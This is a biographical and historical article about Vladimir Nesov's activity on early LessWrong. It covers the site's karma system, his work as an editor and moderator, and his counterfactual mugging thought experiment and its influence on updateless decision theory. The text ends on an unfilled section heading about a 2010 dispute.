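# Vladimir Nesov as editor and commenter on early LessWrong

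## The first LessWrong and Nesov's standing on it

Vladimir Nesov is a long-standing member of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence that the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Nesov was one of its most active members in its early years and wrote mostly short technical comments on other people's posts. He also helped edit the site, and in 2009 he proposed counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment about whether to hand over $100 after a coin toss that could have won you $10,000.

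The thought experiment belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. In the textbook method, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability given that act, adds up the products, and chooses the act with the largest sum. A lottery ticket with a 30% chance of paying $100 is worth $30 by this method, so an agent who cares only about money should buy it at $20 and refuse it at $40. It is less clear how to apply "given that act" when somebody has already predicted the agent's choice and set the payoffs to match. Decision theorists disagree about whether the agent should treat the choice as evidence about what the predictor did or count only what the choice can still cause, and members of LessWrong argued about such cases for years.

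### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* lists Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the 21 contributors on an early snapshot of the blog. Readers could comment but had no automatic way to publish their own posts.

A test version of the new site went live on 26 February 2009. At first only administrators could post, while visitors tried out registration, commenting and threading. On 5 March the site opened posting to every user with more than 20 points of karma, the running total of up and down votes on a member's posts and comments. A wiki followed a week later. The site started with Yudkowsky's old posts from Overcoming Bias and the comments on them.

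Nesov had probably been writing some of those comments. A LessWrong account named Vladimir_Nesov2 has comments answering Yudkowsky and other regulars of the old blog. The import from Overcoming Bias explains the number. In the 2012 thread *Number of Members on LessWrong*, a member who had downloaded every comment on the site explained that the import split one name into several accounts if the commenter had used several email addresses. The remaining evidence that the account is Nesov's is its name and subject matter, which is good evidence but not proof. The writer recalls that he began to think seriously about rationality only when he started to think about AI. Elsewhere he answers someone who had called the odds of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) impossible to estimate. He advises choosing a starting probability, making sure the alternatives sum to one,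 and adjusting on what little evidence there is.

LessWrong 1.0, the first version of the site, ran until March 2018. LessWrong's About page for that period describes a partially moderated community blog with two areas, Main for finished posts and Discussion for topics "not yet ready or not suitable" for a normal post. Editors, including Nesov, promoted the best posts to the front page, which gave casual readers a filtered stream. The company Trike Apps hosted the site and adapted its code from Reddit's open-source code.

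LessWrong's busy period was fairly short. According to a short history on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, Yudkowsky turned mainly to fiction around 2013 and the popular contributor Scott Alexander left to write his own blog. By 2015 activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak. A full-time team relaunched the site on new software. The open beta began in September 2017, so the old and new versions overlapped for some months.

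### Why so much happened in the comments

Two months after LessWrong launched, Yudkowsky (2009) wrote in *Progress Report* that "much more of the action is in the comments" and counted 12,428 comments on 113 articles, about 110 per article. He attributed this partly to the software. Replies appeared directly beneath the comments they answered, which encouraged short answers and long exchanges, and votes moved the best-rated comments to the top. A reader who finished a post would see a strong response, followed by the best reply to it.

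The karma rules also made commenting easier than posting. On the later LessWrong 1.0, members needed 20 points to post in Main and two to post in Discussion, but none to comment. Some threads grew very long. GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, lists two posts from April 2009 with 342 and 360 comments, and an open thread (a page for talk on any subject) from February 2010 reached 857.

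Conversations could also last for years. In that open thread a member, komponisto, complained that the online followers of thinkers like Richard Dawkins pick up little of their quality. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Eliezer_Yudkowsky comments on Open Thread*, replied that this was "more or less exactly the problem that Less Wrong was designed to solve". Fifteen months later another member, TimFreeman, asked how, since voting and folding threads looked much like the features of Digg and Slashdot. People were still adding to the exchange in March 2012. This suited someone who preferred a precise two-line correction to an essay, because later readers would find the correction attached to the claim.

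One commenter on Yudkowsky's progress report, whom others address as Marshall, disputed his account of what rose to the top, writing that the first comment a reader met was "just as likely to be runaway conformity". Another participant thought that well-argued dissent did fine on such sites, drawing both upvotes and a long discussion, and that voters punished only badly expressed dissent. But the same person expected badly expressed agreement to get a small gain or no votes at all, so even on this view voters treated agreement more leniently. A high score on LessWrong reflected some mixture of merit and agreement with the site's prevailing opinion. Several people in the thread wanted separate buttons for the two, while others doubted that voters could tell them apart.

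### How karma worked

In the mature form of LessWrong 1.0, each vote on a Main post changed its author's karma by ten points, while each vote on a Discussion post or any comment changed it by one. A Main post with 30 more upvotes than downvotes therefore earned its author 300 points, as much as 100 comments averaging three points each.

Three points was a decent score for a comment. In April 2009 Nesov wrote seven of the 40 comments on *Zero-based karma coming through* (Yudkowsky, 2009), more than anyone except wmoore, who was deploying the changes to the site. Two of the seven have five points, one has two, one has one and three have zero, for a total of 13. Under the ten-point rule, a Main post with a net score of two would have earned more karma than all seven comments combined.

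LessWrong did not have the ten-point rule from the start. It probably dates from late December 2009, when Yudkowsky published the post "Karma Changes" (GreaterWrong, 2009). The rule's effect on Nesov's karma depended on whether he posted in Main or Discussion. His "Unpacking the Concept of 'Blackmail'", of 10 December 2010, has 36 points and 142 comments (GreaterWrong, 2010). A score like that was worth about 360 karma in Main and about 36 in Discussion.

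Before April 2009 the system had rewarded volume even more directly. Every comment started with one automatic point from its own author, so members gained karma just by commenting. On 8 April Yudkowsky announced that new posts and comments would no longer get this point. A member named Pablo asked for the change to apply to old comments too, because he said a few users wrote poor comments and still had high karma "due to sheer frequency of commenting". Another, dclayh, suggested half-seriously that early adopters might deserve a bonus. The developer wmoore thought the retroactive change was feasible but doubted it was worth making. Nesov was among the early adopters. On 7 March, two days after posting opened, he directed people puzzled by a stuck score to an earlier discussion of the bug, commenting in the thread *posting now enabled* (2009) 14 minutes after the previous comment.

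To stop people from registering an account and voting everything down, wmoore first capped each member's downvotes at their karma, then raised the cap to four times their karma. Nesov wanted to see how many downvotes he had used. When told that a warning would appear at the limit, he objected that he wanted to "reserve that power for where I see fit to apply it". When mattnewport pointed out that he could take back an old downvote to free up a new one, Nesov called that an obvious solution to a situation there was no need to get into. Both of Nesov's replies earned five points.

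*Who posts on Hacker News?*, an analysis of a similar site for programmers, describes karma as a mixture of how often and for how long people contribute, how much others appreciate their contributions, and how visible the discussions are. The analysis found karma a reasonable guide to who was prominent, as long as nobody took the exact number or ranking too seriously. On LessWrong 1.0, karma also depended heavily on whether someone wrote posts or comments, because of the factor of ten.

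Some useful work earned no karma, which came only from votes on posts and comments. In May 2009, for example, Nesov left a signed note on the LessWrong Wiki's *Talk:Bias* (2009) page, arguing that the article's list of references was too long and should be cut to a few focused ones. Votes also could not show whether a comment had changed the mind of the one person working on the problem.

### Where Nesov ranked

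The earliest trace of a ranking is in a spring 2009 conversation about the site's list of top contributors. One member told another that the list placed them above thomblake and below "Vladimir". This is probably Nesov, but the archive also has an account named Vladimir_Golovin3, and Vladimir Slepnev had argued with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias. The list was also unreliable. People in the same conversation complained that it updated slowly and left out members with more karma than some of those on it.

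The threads don't record his rank for 2010 to 2017. LessWrong 1.0 had a second list, of top contributors over the last 30 days, and a member asked in *meta karma for last 30 days* why it had disappeared. These lists were live displays, so a member's place in a given month survives only if someone copied it down.

The download of all comments made in the summer of 2012 shows that few users commented heavily. About 4,400 users had commented since August 2009. Of these, 429 had written at least 100 comments, 57 at least 1,000, and only 13 at least 2,500. The count gives an individual figure for wedrifid, who had written more than 10,000 comments, but not for Nesov. Nesov may well have done the count himself, since a reply calls the person who did it "Vladmir", with no surname.

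A firm figure for Nesov's standing comes only from much later, when the leaderboard LessWrong displayed in June 2026 ranked him 13th of 185,779 accounts, with 38,558 points. Yudkowsky led with 163,110, more than four times as many. Wei Dai, the other member named most often in the decision-theory threads, was eighth with 46,193, and wedrifid was tenth with 42,655. Two more veterans, cousin_it and Alicorn, were 17th and 20th. At three points a comment, Nesov's total would take nearly 13,000 comments. His true count is surely lower, because posts and heavier votes also contributed, but the total doesn't show by how much.

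Some votes count for more on the relaunched site, where a vote's strength depends on who casts it. jimrandomh and others explain in the site's guide to voting that an ordinary vote is worth one point, or two from a member with at least 1,000 karma. Members can also cast a strong vote, worth from one to 16 points. At his 2026 karma total, Nesov's strong vote is worth ten points, and Yudkowsky's is worth 13. A strong upvote from either of them on a comment is worth more than three well-received comments together were in 2010.

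Nesov had defended something similar in the April 2009 thread. He wanted the site to treat votes as raw data from which an algorithm would calculate each user's standing, and he compared giving high-karma users extra weight to electing moderators. The member thomblake had also wondered about such weighting but hadn't proposed it, because he feared an echo chamber and, having high karma himself, stood to gain. Nesov answered that any such system ultimately derives from what the founders thought the forum was for.

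The 2026 total also includes votes on work that has little to do with early LessWrong. In recent years Nesov has written a good deal about the computing power behind AI models, on LessWrong and on its sister site, the Alignment Forum. In one comment he corrects a text that compared the power use of AI data centers to the yearly consumption of up to 1,000 American households. He points out that the text confused power with energy, and that a cluster of 100,000 of the AI chips then in use draws as much power as about 121,000 households. The comment's manner is much the same as in 2009, but its upvotes were not for his work as an editor or a decision theorist. His 13th place is good evidence of a long and well-regarded presence, but not of where he stood in 2010.

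## What Nesov did as an editor and moderator

On LessWrong 1.0, a few people could promote other members' posts to the front page, correct them, or remove them. Nesov could correct and remove posts. He does not seem to have promoted any, although many members assumed that editors were supposed to.

### The published rules

The site's rules encouraged that assumption. Yudkowsky (2009) wrote in *About Less Wrong* that "the editors" chose promoted posts for "substantive new content, clear argument, good writing, popularity, and importance". A post that mainly passed on a link had to be truly excellent to qualify. Readers could still find unpromoted posts in the site's lists of new and popular posts.

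Yudkowsky gave "moderators" the job of correcting posts. They could fix HTML problems "or other misfeatures" in posts and comments, and add or remove tags, the labels that group posts by topic. "Misfeatures" is vague enough that a zealous moderator could have used it to justify a lot of rewriting.

Moderators would also delete spam comments at once and might remove off-topic top-level posts. Yudkowsky advised members whose comments kept drawing heavy downvotes to "take the hint" and change approach or go elsewhere. Moderators might delete later comments from those who didn't. Voters did most of the filtering before moderators stepped in, because the software collapsed any comment at −3 or lower for most readers.

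In the site's software, an editor could correct other people's posts. A moderator could see reported material and "ban" it, which on LessWrong meant removing a post or comment as well as shutting out a user. Nesov was an editor in the software's sense, whereas the About page used "editors" to mean whoever picked the front page.

### Who the editors were

Members eventually asked who the editors were, and in a thread on the question, one wanted to know whether the site had a published list. Another, whom others call Zack, signed himself the "Less Wrong Reference Desk" and linked to four lists, one each for the moderators and editors of Main and of Discussion. The member who had raised the subject had searched the site and the wiki without success, and thanked him and asked how he had found them.

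The lists also puzzled one member, who had understood "editors" to mean those who could promote posts, namely Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and perhaps one or two others. Yudkowsky had an "Editor" label beside his karma score, but the people on the list did not. The member wondered whether one of the two groups needed a new name.

One of the listed editors, apparently Nesov, then explained that there were currently three of them: himself, Alicorn and Louie. They fixed technical problems with posts' markup and tags but did not promote posts, which he assumed only Yudkowsky did. Some stored copies of the thread omit commenters' names, but a member who followed up addressed "Zack, Vlad, Other editors". Zack had supplied the links, which suggests that Vlad wrote the explanation.

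Even as an editor, Nesov could only assume who ran the front page. Another participant had quoted the published criteria for promotion and complained that they left out who applied them. That participant asked whether anyone besides Yudkowsky could promote an article, whether anyone could reverse a promotion, and whether the editors voted. The member who had started the thread asked for a description of each position's powers, an answer about promotion, and a single wiki page that a search for "editor" or "moderator" would find. Nesov's guess about Yudkowsky was the closest thing to an answer on promotion. Corrections were easier to check because a wiki page listed every edit the editors made.

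### "However inane"

In the same thread, one participant told a moderator that they could ban things and see reported and banned material, but should generally ban only spam and not what real users had written, "however inane". The participant linked to two pages of reported posts and comments that ordinary members could not open, and added that "matt" had probably sent a private message that the moderator had missed.

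Both people's names are missing. The recipient had evidently become a moderator without knowing what the job involved. The adviser knew the moderators' pages and how new moderators learned of their powers, so it could be Nesov, but it could also be another moderator or someone at Trike Apps, the site's host. The advice is better evidence of how moderators generally behaved than of Nesov's personal views. A second moderator, probably Alicorn, described the same restraint in 2012. She read or skimmed everything on LessWrong but called herself timid. Because she did not know what she was supposed to ban or edit, she banned only spam and corrected only obvious formatting, spelling and grammar errors. She had asked Yudkowsky for guidelines that June, and he had told her that the problem needed a software change.

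The remark about a private message may also explain why no announcement of Nesov's appointment has been found. "Matt" is probably the Mattf whom the LessWrong Wiki's *Administration* page names alongside Trike as responsible for hosting. If he gave a member new powers and told them privately, the public would have seen nothing. A later moderator, NancyLebovitz, was introduced in a post of 13 January 2015, which is listed in *LW Moderation*, LessWrong's index of posts about moderation.

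Nesov was a moderator by about September 2012, when another member praised his work in the role. The date he stopped is unknown. The wiki's administration page, from 2017 or later, names the member Vaniver as "benevolent dictator" and elo as community administrator, and does not mention Nesov. But the page covers who owned and ran parts of the site and doesn't list ordinary moderators, so his absence is only weak evidence that he had stopped. LessWrong's list of the team behind the relaunched site does have a heading for moderators, and he is not under it.

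### What he can be shown to have done

No specific post that Nesov corrected, moved or removed has been found. This isn't surprising for corrections, since people rarely argue over a repaired link. Moving posts was more contentious. Somebody did move posts out of Main, where each vote was worth ten points of karma, and one member described this as strong negative feedback for an author bold enough to post there.

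Members disagreed about the standard for such moves. Some cited a rule, which they attributed to Yudkowsky, that Main and Discussion differed only in quality as measured by votes. The member who had complained about negative feedback answered that it still mattered whether software made the decision or "a human pulls the trigger". He had joined the previous September and had never seen a post go the other way, from Discussion to Main. Nobody in the exchange named the person who moved the posts.

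Moderators other than Nesov issued the bans that members discussed most. Kaj_Sotala banned the user Eugine_Nier in July 2014 for mass-downvoting opponents in retaliation. In January 2016, Viliam_Bur banned two accounts that he identified as Eugine_Nier returning. According to the 2016 notice, moderators banned fewer than one account a year on average, excluding spam. At that rate, even a busy moderator could serve for years without banning anyone but spammers.

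Slightly more evidence survives of Nesov's wiki work. His May 2009 note on the bias article's references is an editor's request about presentation. The LessWrong Wiki's entry on his thought experiment, *Counterfactual mugging*, links to his original post, but without its editing history the entry is not evidence that he wrote any of it. When Yudkowsky put a deletion policy on the wiki and a reader complained that nothing linked to it, someone added links from the page on moderation tools and from the sidebar. This may have been Nesov, who did similar work, but anyone with a wiki account could have added them.

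Such work needed volunteers because contributing to the wiki was a nuisance. Members had to create a separate account, and the wiki had trouble with spam. In 2012 one member suggested using the main site's login, restricting edits to people with more than 100 karma, and letting readers vote on edits, so that people who wanted karma would improve the articles. gwern, a prolific contributor, thought these changes probably wouldn't help much.

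### The toll-thread proposal

The fullest evidence of Nesov's thinking as a moderator comes from an argument about trolls. Around the start of September 2012, LessWrong began deducting five karma points from members who replied to any comment at −3 or lower. The debate was heated enough that on 1 September metatroll (2012) posted a parody, *Dealing with meta-discussion and the signal to noise ratio*, which voters took down to −34. A member used it to test the new rule and found that the deduction applied to replies to downvoted comments but not to comments on downvoted posts.

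Members soon found other problems. Someone who wanted to answer a comment at −3 could upvote it first and avoid the charge. One member had twice been charged for replying to comments that were not trolling and were downvoted only because people disagreed with them. A reply started at zero, whatever the score of the comment above it, so once one person had been charged, everyone else could continue the argument beneath that reply without a charge. Yudkowsky suggested extending the charge automatically to everything below a downvoted comment.

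Nesov preferred to leave the decision to a moderator, who could declare a thread or a whole post a "Toll Thread". Under his proposal, anyone who then commented there would lose about five karma per comment, whatever the comment's position and whoever wrote it. The toll would no longer depend on any single comment's score, so upvoting would not avoid it and an unpopular but serious comment would not trigger it. A moderator could lift the toll later.

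Ordinary forums close such threads. Nesov explained that he had chosen a milder measure so that moderators would find it easier to act in disputed cases and would cause less anger when they did, which would make it safer to give the button to more people. At the time, moderators could only ban. Banning a post also destroyed all its comments, which Nesov called "something I strongly disapprove of being at all possible", while banning comments meant removing each new one as it appeared. Moderators could not take either decision lightly, so in milder cases they did nothing.

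One member called Nesov "a particularly active and helpful moderator" and believed he could run the system well, but doubted that it would scale or even work without him. Nesov answered that really bad threads were rare, so the site would not need many moderators to deal with them. Someone else responded to his remark that moderators "could be given the power" by asking "By whom?" Voters downvoted the question, which prompted a complaint that readers should want to know who decided the site's policies. The questioner had a point, because members had asked the same thing about promotion and received a guess.

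Other people in the thread wanted to ban persistent trolls. A toll is weak against someone with a lot of karma, since 1,000 points would cover 200 comments. One critic calculated that a member whom several people were accusing of trolling would take about 27 months to run out of karma at his current rate of loss. Nesov's proposal was meant to stop everyone else from joining in, and a small toll might have worked better on them, because most people have little to gain from a bad argument.

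He did not press the idea. He thought it was probably not worth programming yet and expected the existing penalty for direct replies to be enough.

### How much influence the role gave him

Nesov's power to correct posts gave him little say over what people discussed, since corrections made a post easier to read without changing its argument or its place on the site. Tags had more potential to influence discussion because they determined what readers found when they looked up a subject. In 2012, a member complained that people used tags very badly, which made material on a topic harder to find than necessary. The member had still found a lot of interesting material through tags, and wanted users with enough karma to be able to edit them.

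Other members' reactions to deletions suggest that the power to remove content could have mattered a great deal, but moderators who banned only spam had already given up most of that power. Yudkowsky's deletions caused the real trouble. In one dispute, a member demanded a public and consistent moderation policy, asked why a supposed community blog had "dictatorial post deletion", and wanted Yudkowsky to apologize for the chilling effect. Yudkowsky described his deletion policy as an attempt "to codify the informal rules I've been working by".

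Whoever controlled promotion could choose which posts every casual visitor saw and which were left to the regulars. Nesov guessed that only Yudkowsky had this control. If he was right, an editor who wanted a post on decision theory to reach more readers could only vote for it, link to it, or comment on it, like any other member.

The role also gave Nesov little control over the site's rules. He had already argued on the site's issue tracker that banning a post should not remove its comments, but by his own account he won little support. Yudkowsky made the decisions about the software. In September 2012 he wrote that he had largely given up trying to judge what the community wanted by listening to the people who argued in threads about how to run the site. He put more trust in what he had heard at a training camp that July and at a recent dinner party of Alicorn's, and he had told Alicorn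 to moderate far more aggressively. One member replied that anyone who cared how LessWrong was run should apparently move to California and start going to Alicorn's dinners.

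## Counterfactual mugging and the decision-theory threads

Nesov's best-known contribution to LessWrong is the post "Counterfactual Mugging", which he published on 19 March 2009, two weeks after the site opened posting to ordinary members. It takes about two minutes to read and drew 299 comments, according to the LessWrong Wiki. MBlume (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, called the reaction "the biggest hornet's nest I've ever seen on LW".

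### The problem as Nesov posed it

Omega, an imagined being that reliably predicts people's choices and never lies, comes to you and says it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 after tails. You knew nothing about the game until now, and you will never meet Omega again.

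Nesov's post works out what each answer is worth before the toss. Someone who would refuse gets nothing either way, so refusing is worth $0. Someone who would pay loses $100 in one case and gains $10,000 in the other:

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

After the coin has come up tails, paying only costs $100.

With advance warning, you could have committed yourself to paying, for example by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused Omega. Nesov ruled this out by having Omega turn up unannounced. A reader might also pay for the sake of a real copy who saw heads, because in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Nesov ruled this out in a postscript by specifying that the coin comes up tails in practically all branches, which makes the $10,000 purely hypothetical.

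Nesov closed by asking whether giving up $100 for "only counterfactual benefit" was "an example of winning". "Rationalists should win" was a LessWrong slogan that members often applied to Newcomb's problem. In that problem, Omega offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, which contains $1 million only if Omega predicted that you would leave the open one. People who take only the closed box end up rich, so the slogan supports that choice. In counterfactual mugging, people who would pay do better on average across both results of the coin toss, but anyone actually asked to pay keeps more money by refusing. Nesov later explained that he had designed the problem to sound like the opposite of "play to win".

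### Whether one half still applies

Several commenters refused to pay. One said he would have agreed while the chances were even, but "now that they're 1 and 0, I have no reason to agree". Another argued that rationalists are supposed to update on new information, so it makes no sense to act like an earlier self who lacked it. The objection to precommitment was that it can only be done before the coin lands.

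MBlume replied that, for a rational agent, what to do in a situation and what to precommit to doing in it should be the same question. Another commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, argued from his work on AI that a machine able to rewrite itself and expecting offers like Omega's would turn itself into one that pays. He saw little point in studying decision theories that an agent would abandon on reflection. His argument is a good reason to build an AI that pays, but it is weaker as advice to a person who first hears of the game after losing it and cannot rewrite himself.

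Even among those who would pay, it was unclear where the probability of one half came from. MBlume had proposed doing whatever his past self would have committed to with "perfect knowledge", then noticed that this would include knowing the result of the toss. In his later post he replaced the coin with a red or blue marble in an urn. You have spent years estimating the odds of each color, and your estimates have gone up and down. Omega looks at the marble and asks for payment if it is blue. It also shows you several years of prices from a prediction market on the color, which you had not known about. The moment before the toss is an obvious place to judge from with a coin, but with the marble you would have to say which of these estimates counts, and why.

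Other commenters invented a rival being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. With Nesov's amounts, paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead is below about 33%. The commenter who calculated this got 9/29, about 31%, because he took the loss to be a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth. Nesov answered that he was recommending a commitment only for "exactly the situation I described", not a promise to give $100 to anyone who asks. The problem stipulates that Omega exists and gives no reason to expect No-mega.

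A stronger reply to those who refused to pay came ten years later. In December 2019 Chris Leong, another LessWrong member, asked why anyone should pay, and he and cousin_it independently arrived at a symmetric version of the problem. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin falls, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would also have paid after the other result. Someone willing to pay gains $9,900 after either result, while someone who ignores what would have happened after the other result gets nothing. The case for paying therefore no longer depends on averaging over the two results.

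One participant objected that an agent who updates might pay here too. If you expect to act the same way after heads and after tails, your paying now is evidence that Omega predicted payment. Someone replied that the two versions of you see different results and need not act alike, and somebody suggested charging $200 after tails to separate the two choices. Even if that works, the symmetric case shows only that ignoring counterfactuals altogether can lose you money. You could still care about them when you are repaid for it and refuse to pay in Nesov's original case, although one member called that position "an unprincipled fudge".

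### "Out of character just this once"

In June 2009 a critic, apparently Vladimir Slepnev, who posted as cousin_it, told Nesov that he did not see the problem. He argued that before the toss, the best program you can write for yourself is one that pays the $100. After a losing toss, the best program keeps the money and, if you expect to meet more beings like Omega, becomes trustworthy later. The best program changes, he said, because you have more information when you write it.

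Nesov pointed out that people cannot rewrite themselves like that and that the problem rules out further meetings. He also argued more generally that whatever program you could write after learning the result, you could have written beforehand as a conditional instruction for tails. Whatever you actually do after tails carries out a conditional instruction that was already in your head, even if you never deliberately chose it.

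The critic answered with two precise problems. In the first, you submit a program that prints 0 or 1, and printing 1 costs $100. In the second, printing 1 wins $10,000 or loses $100 with equal probability. The first program should print 0 and the second should print 1. He accused Nesov and Yudkowsky of insisting, for grand philosophical reasons, that one program must be best for both. Then he asked Nesov to "go out of character just this once" and give a mathematical formulation that showed his theory had some application.

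Nesov's conditional suggests an answer to this. The critic's first problem leaves out part of what the choice after tails affects, because Omega looks at that choice when deciding what to pay after heads. A full strategy lists what you do after each result, and changing the entry for tails changes your winnings after heads. The critic could accept this and still say that, once tails has come up, only the money he can still lose should count. Nesov's argument doesn't prove that you must judge the choice from before the toss, only that you can.

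Nesov did not supply the mathematics. He said the work was in progress and that he would have written it up if he could state everything clearly. He thought the informal remarks "here and there" were enough to convey at least the problem.

### Updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky had no formal answer either. He had been working on timeless decision theory, which he summed up in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) as choosing as though you controlled the output of your computation. This handles Newcomb's problem well. Your choice and Omega's prediction come from the same computation, so choosing only the closed box also settles what Omega put there. But in counterfactual mugging, an agent that updates on hearing "tails" gives heads a probability of zero, so it ignores the $10,000 when calculating expected value.

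On 20 July 2009 Yudkowsky listed counterfactual mugging among the problems he could not solve, because he had no "general theory which replies 'Yes'". He wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, but couldn't formally express how a decision in one state of knowledge should depend on another. One reader, surprised because he had assumed that timeless decision theory covered the case, spent four hours trying to write his own formalism and failed.

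Just over three weeks later, Wei Dai (2009) offered one in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, presenting it as a synthesis of ideas from the forum with a few of his own. It became known as updateless decision theory. Dai's agent knows its own source code and has an input consisting of everything it remembers and observes. It considers the programs that might describe the world, estimates how each would run for each answer the agent's code could give to that input, and gives the answer with the best expected result across all of them. It never rules out a possible world because an observation conflicts with it.

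Counterfactual mugging was Dai's first example. His AI starts with $100. If it would pay, it ends with $0 after the losing toss and $10,100 after the winning one, an average of $5,050. If it would refuse, it keeps $100 either way. The difference of $4,950 matches Nesov's figure, and the AI reaches the same answer before and after hearing the result of the toss.

Dai used a second example to show that an agent that never updates can still behave as if it learns whenever learning is useful. In this example, the AI predicts the colors of balls drawn from an urn holding five red and five white. The best policy assigns a separate prediction to each possible history of draws, and these predictions match the ones that ordinary updating would give.

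Nesov described the difference between the two theories in much the same way, saying that timeless decision theory chooses an action in each state of knowledge, while an updateless theory chooses the whole strategy. He also called the updateless approach "rather vacuous". He thought it was consistent almost by definition and gave little guidance on how to find the best strategy. Dai's version had a similar gap, since the AI relied on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to know how its answer would affect Omega's prediction, and Dai did not specify how the subroutine worked.

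### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Nesov and Dai soon disagreed about what that subroutine should do. Suppose Omega uses a digit of pi in place of the coin, and the AI can calculate the digit. Dai thought the AI should calculate it and refuse to pay if the digit was the losing one. If the digit was the winning one, Omega's simulation of the AI would calculate the same digit and pay, so the AI would apparently still collect the prize.

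Nesov replied that this misread what Omega predicts, which is what you would do if the digit were the losing one, even when it isn't. The same day, 5 September 2009, he turned the comment into a post, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009). In the post, Omega finds the step in your decision procedure that calculates whether the digit is odd or even, replaces the true result with the opposite one, and runs the rest. If the altered procedure refuses to pay, you lose the $10,000. Nesov wanted to counter the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth could not have been different.

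Dai imagined Omega using the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, and asked how it would work out what you would do if 0 were odd. He concluded that such questions have no objective answer and depend on how somebody happened to write Omega, in which case no decision procedure could be consistent across all of them. Nesov thought the difference was one of degree. What you know about a particular digit of pi comes from one calculation, which is fairly easy to isolate and alter. Whether 1 is even affects nearly everything you know about arithmetic, so altering that would be much harder.

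Dai's objection was serious because Nesov had no general method for finding the right step in a real mind. Nesov later said that he would put things differently and still had "serious gaps" in his understanding. He was also less sure than his formula suggests about what a person should do in the original problem. At first he thought you should pay, because the updateless approach recommended it. Then he thought you shouldn't, because human brains probably stop caring about an alternative once they learn it did not happen. By the September thread, he was unsure about the brain but trusted the theory as the better standard.

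The logical version was still being discussed in March 2012, though the original post had drawn only 21 comments. That month, *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* listed it as related reading, and *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considered an AI that writes a program to face Omega on its behalf, when the program will be able to calculate the digit and the AI cannot. Consistency seemed to require the program to pay even if the digit was as obvious to it as 2+2=4. The post looked for a way to avoid this conclusion and mentioned that Nesov had an idea, "but I can't parse it yet".

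A partial answer appeared in September 2013 in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, written after a meeting of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's AI research organization. The notes suggest that an agent should pay in the digit-of-pi case, as Nesov held, but should calculate the digit if someone offers it an ordinary bet. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) still listed the difficulty of combining updatelessness with uncertainty about mathematics among the major open problems in decision theory in *Embedded Agency*, their survey of the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on.

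### Programs without parameters

A year after the logical version of counterfactual mugging, Nesov (2010) took up a puzzle about Dai's theory in *Controlling Constant Programs*. If the world is a program with no inputs, its code already fixes its output, so it is unclear how an agent inside it can control anything.

In Nesov's answer, the agent does not know the output, but it can make statements about its own decision true by deciding. In Newcomb's problem, the agent might prove that taking one box implies an output of $1,000,000 and that taking both implies $1,000. Nesov called such a proof a "moral argument" for taking one box, and the agent would act on it. Only one of the implications describes what happens. The other is trivially true because its first half is false, but the agent can't tell in advance which is which.

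He also warned against marking one place in the program as "the agent's choice". Omega's prediction may come from different code that always gives the same answer as the agent, and an agent that looks only at the marked place will miss that code. The agent has to work out for itself everything that depends on its decision. Nesov named this ambient control, because the agent might affect the world from anywhere in the program. In 2012 another member used both the framework and the name in *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, where ADT stands for ambient decision theory.

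Demski and Garrabrant showed that proofs of this kind can lead an agent to choose $5 over $10. The agent takes the $5 if it can prove that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing. If it finds such a proof, it takes the $5, so "I take the $10" is false, and a false statement implies anything, including that the agent gets nothing. A proof of the claim would therefore make the claim true, and by Löb's theorem this is enough for the claim to be provable. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The comments under Nesov's post mention a safeguard in which the agent does anything it proves it won't do, so that it can never rule out an action by proof.

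### Who came up with what

Others had thought of problems with this structure before Nesov. In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described the ideas of Josh von Korff, a physics student at Berkeley, who imagined a traveler in ancient Greece meeting either a beggar or a god each day. Von Korff proposed planning all your future decisions to maximize expected utility as of now, then sticking to the plan. Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* has a version of Newcomb's problem in which it is rational to give up $1,000 even though the large box is empty. Drescher told the forum that Nesov had removed unnecessary complications from the scenario and made the point "more clearly, succinctly and dramatically".

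Nesov's solution was to judge the whole strategy without updating, and it first spread through his comments. Yudkowsky congratulated Dai on solving counterfactual mugging and tentatively attributed the problem to Drescher. Dai replied that Nesov deserved credit for both the problem and the no-update solution, and that he himself had understood Nesov's idea and restated it more clearly. Nesov said that he had been discussing the approach for months and did not think it especially new, since it applied ordinary expected-value reasoning to strategies instead of single acts. For a while one participant, evidently Yudkowsky, called the result "Nesov-Dai decision theory".

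Dai was probably generous, because his post gave the theory not only clearer wording but also an explicit algorithm that others could criticize and extend. Slepnev, the likely critic of June 2009, later found a working procedure by which an agent could prove what it needed to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Nesov credited that result to Slepnev, and the broader ideas behind ambient control to Yudkowsky and Dai. He also wrote at least ten of the 61 comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010), which set out the updateless theory for a wider readership.

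Later authors mostly cite Nesov for counterfactual mugging. Demski and Garrabrant credit him with the problem and Dai with updateless decision theory. By then Garrabrant had devised a variant, a poker game in which a player who would reveal a low card lets an opponent who can predict him infer when he holds a high one. Garrabrant said he preferred it to the original because counterfactual mugging feels as if it is trying to trick you.

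## The 2010 dispute over his terse comments

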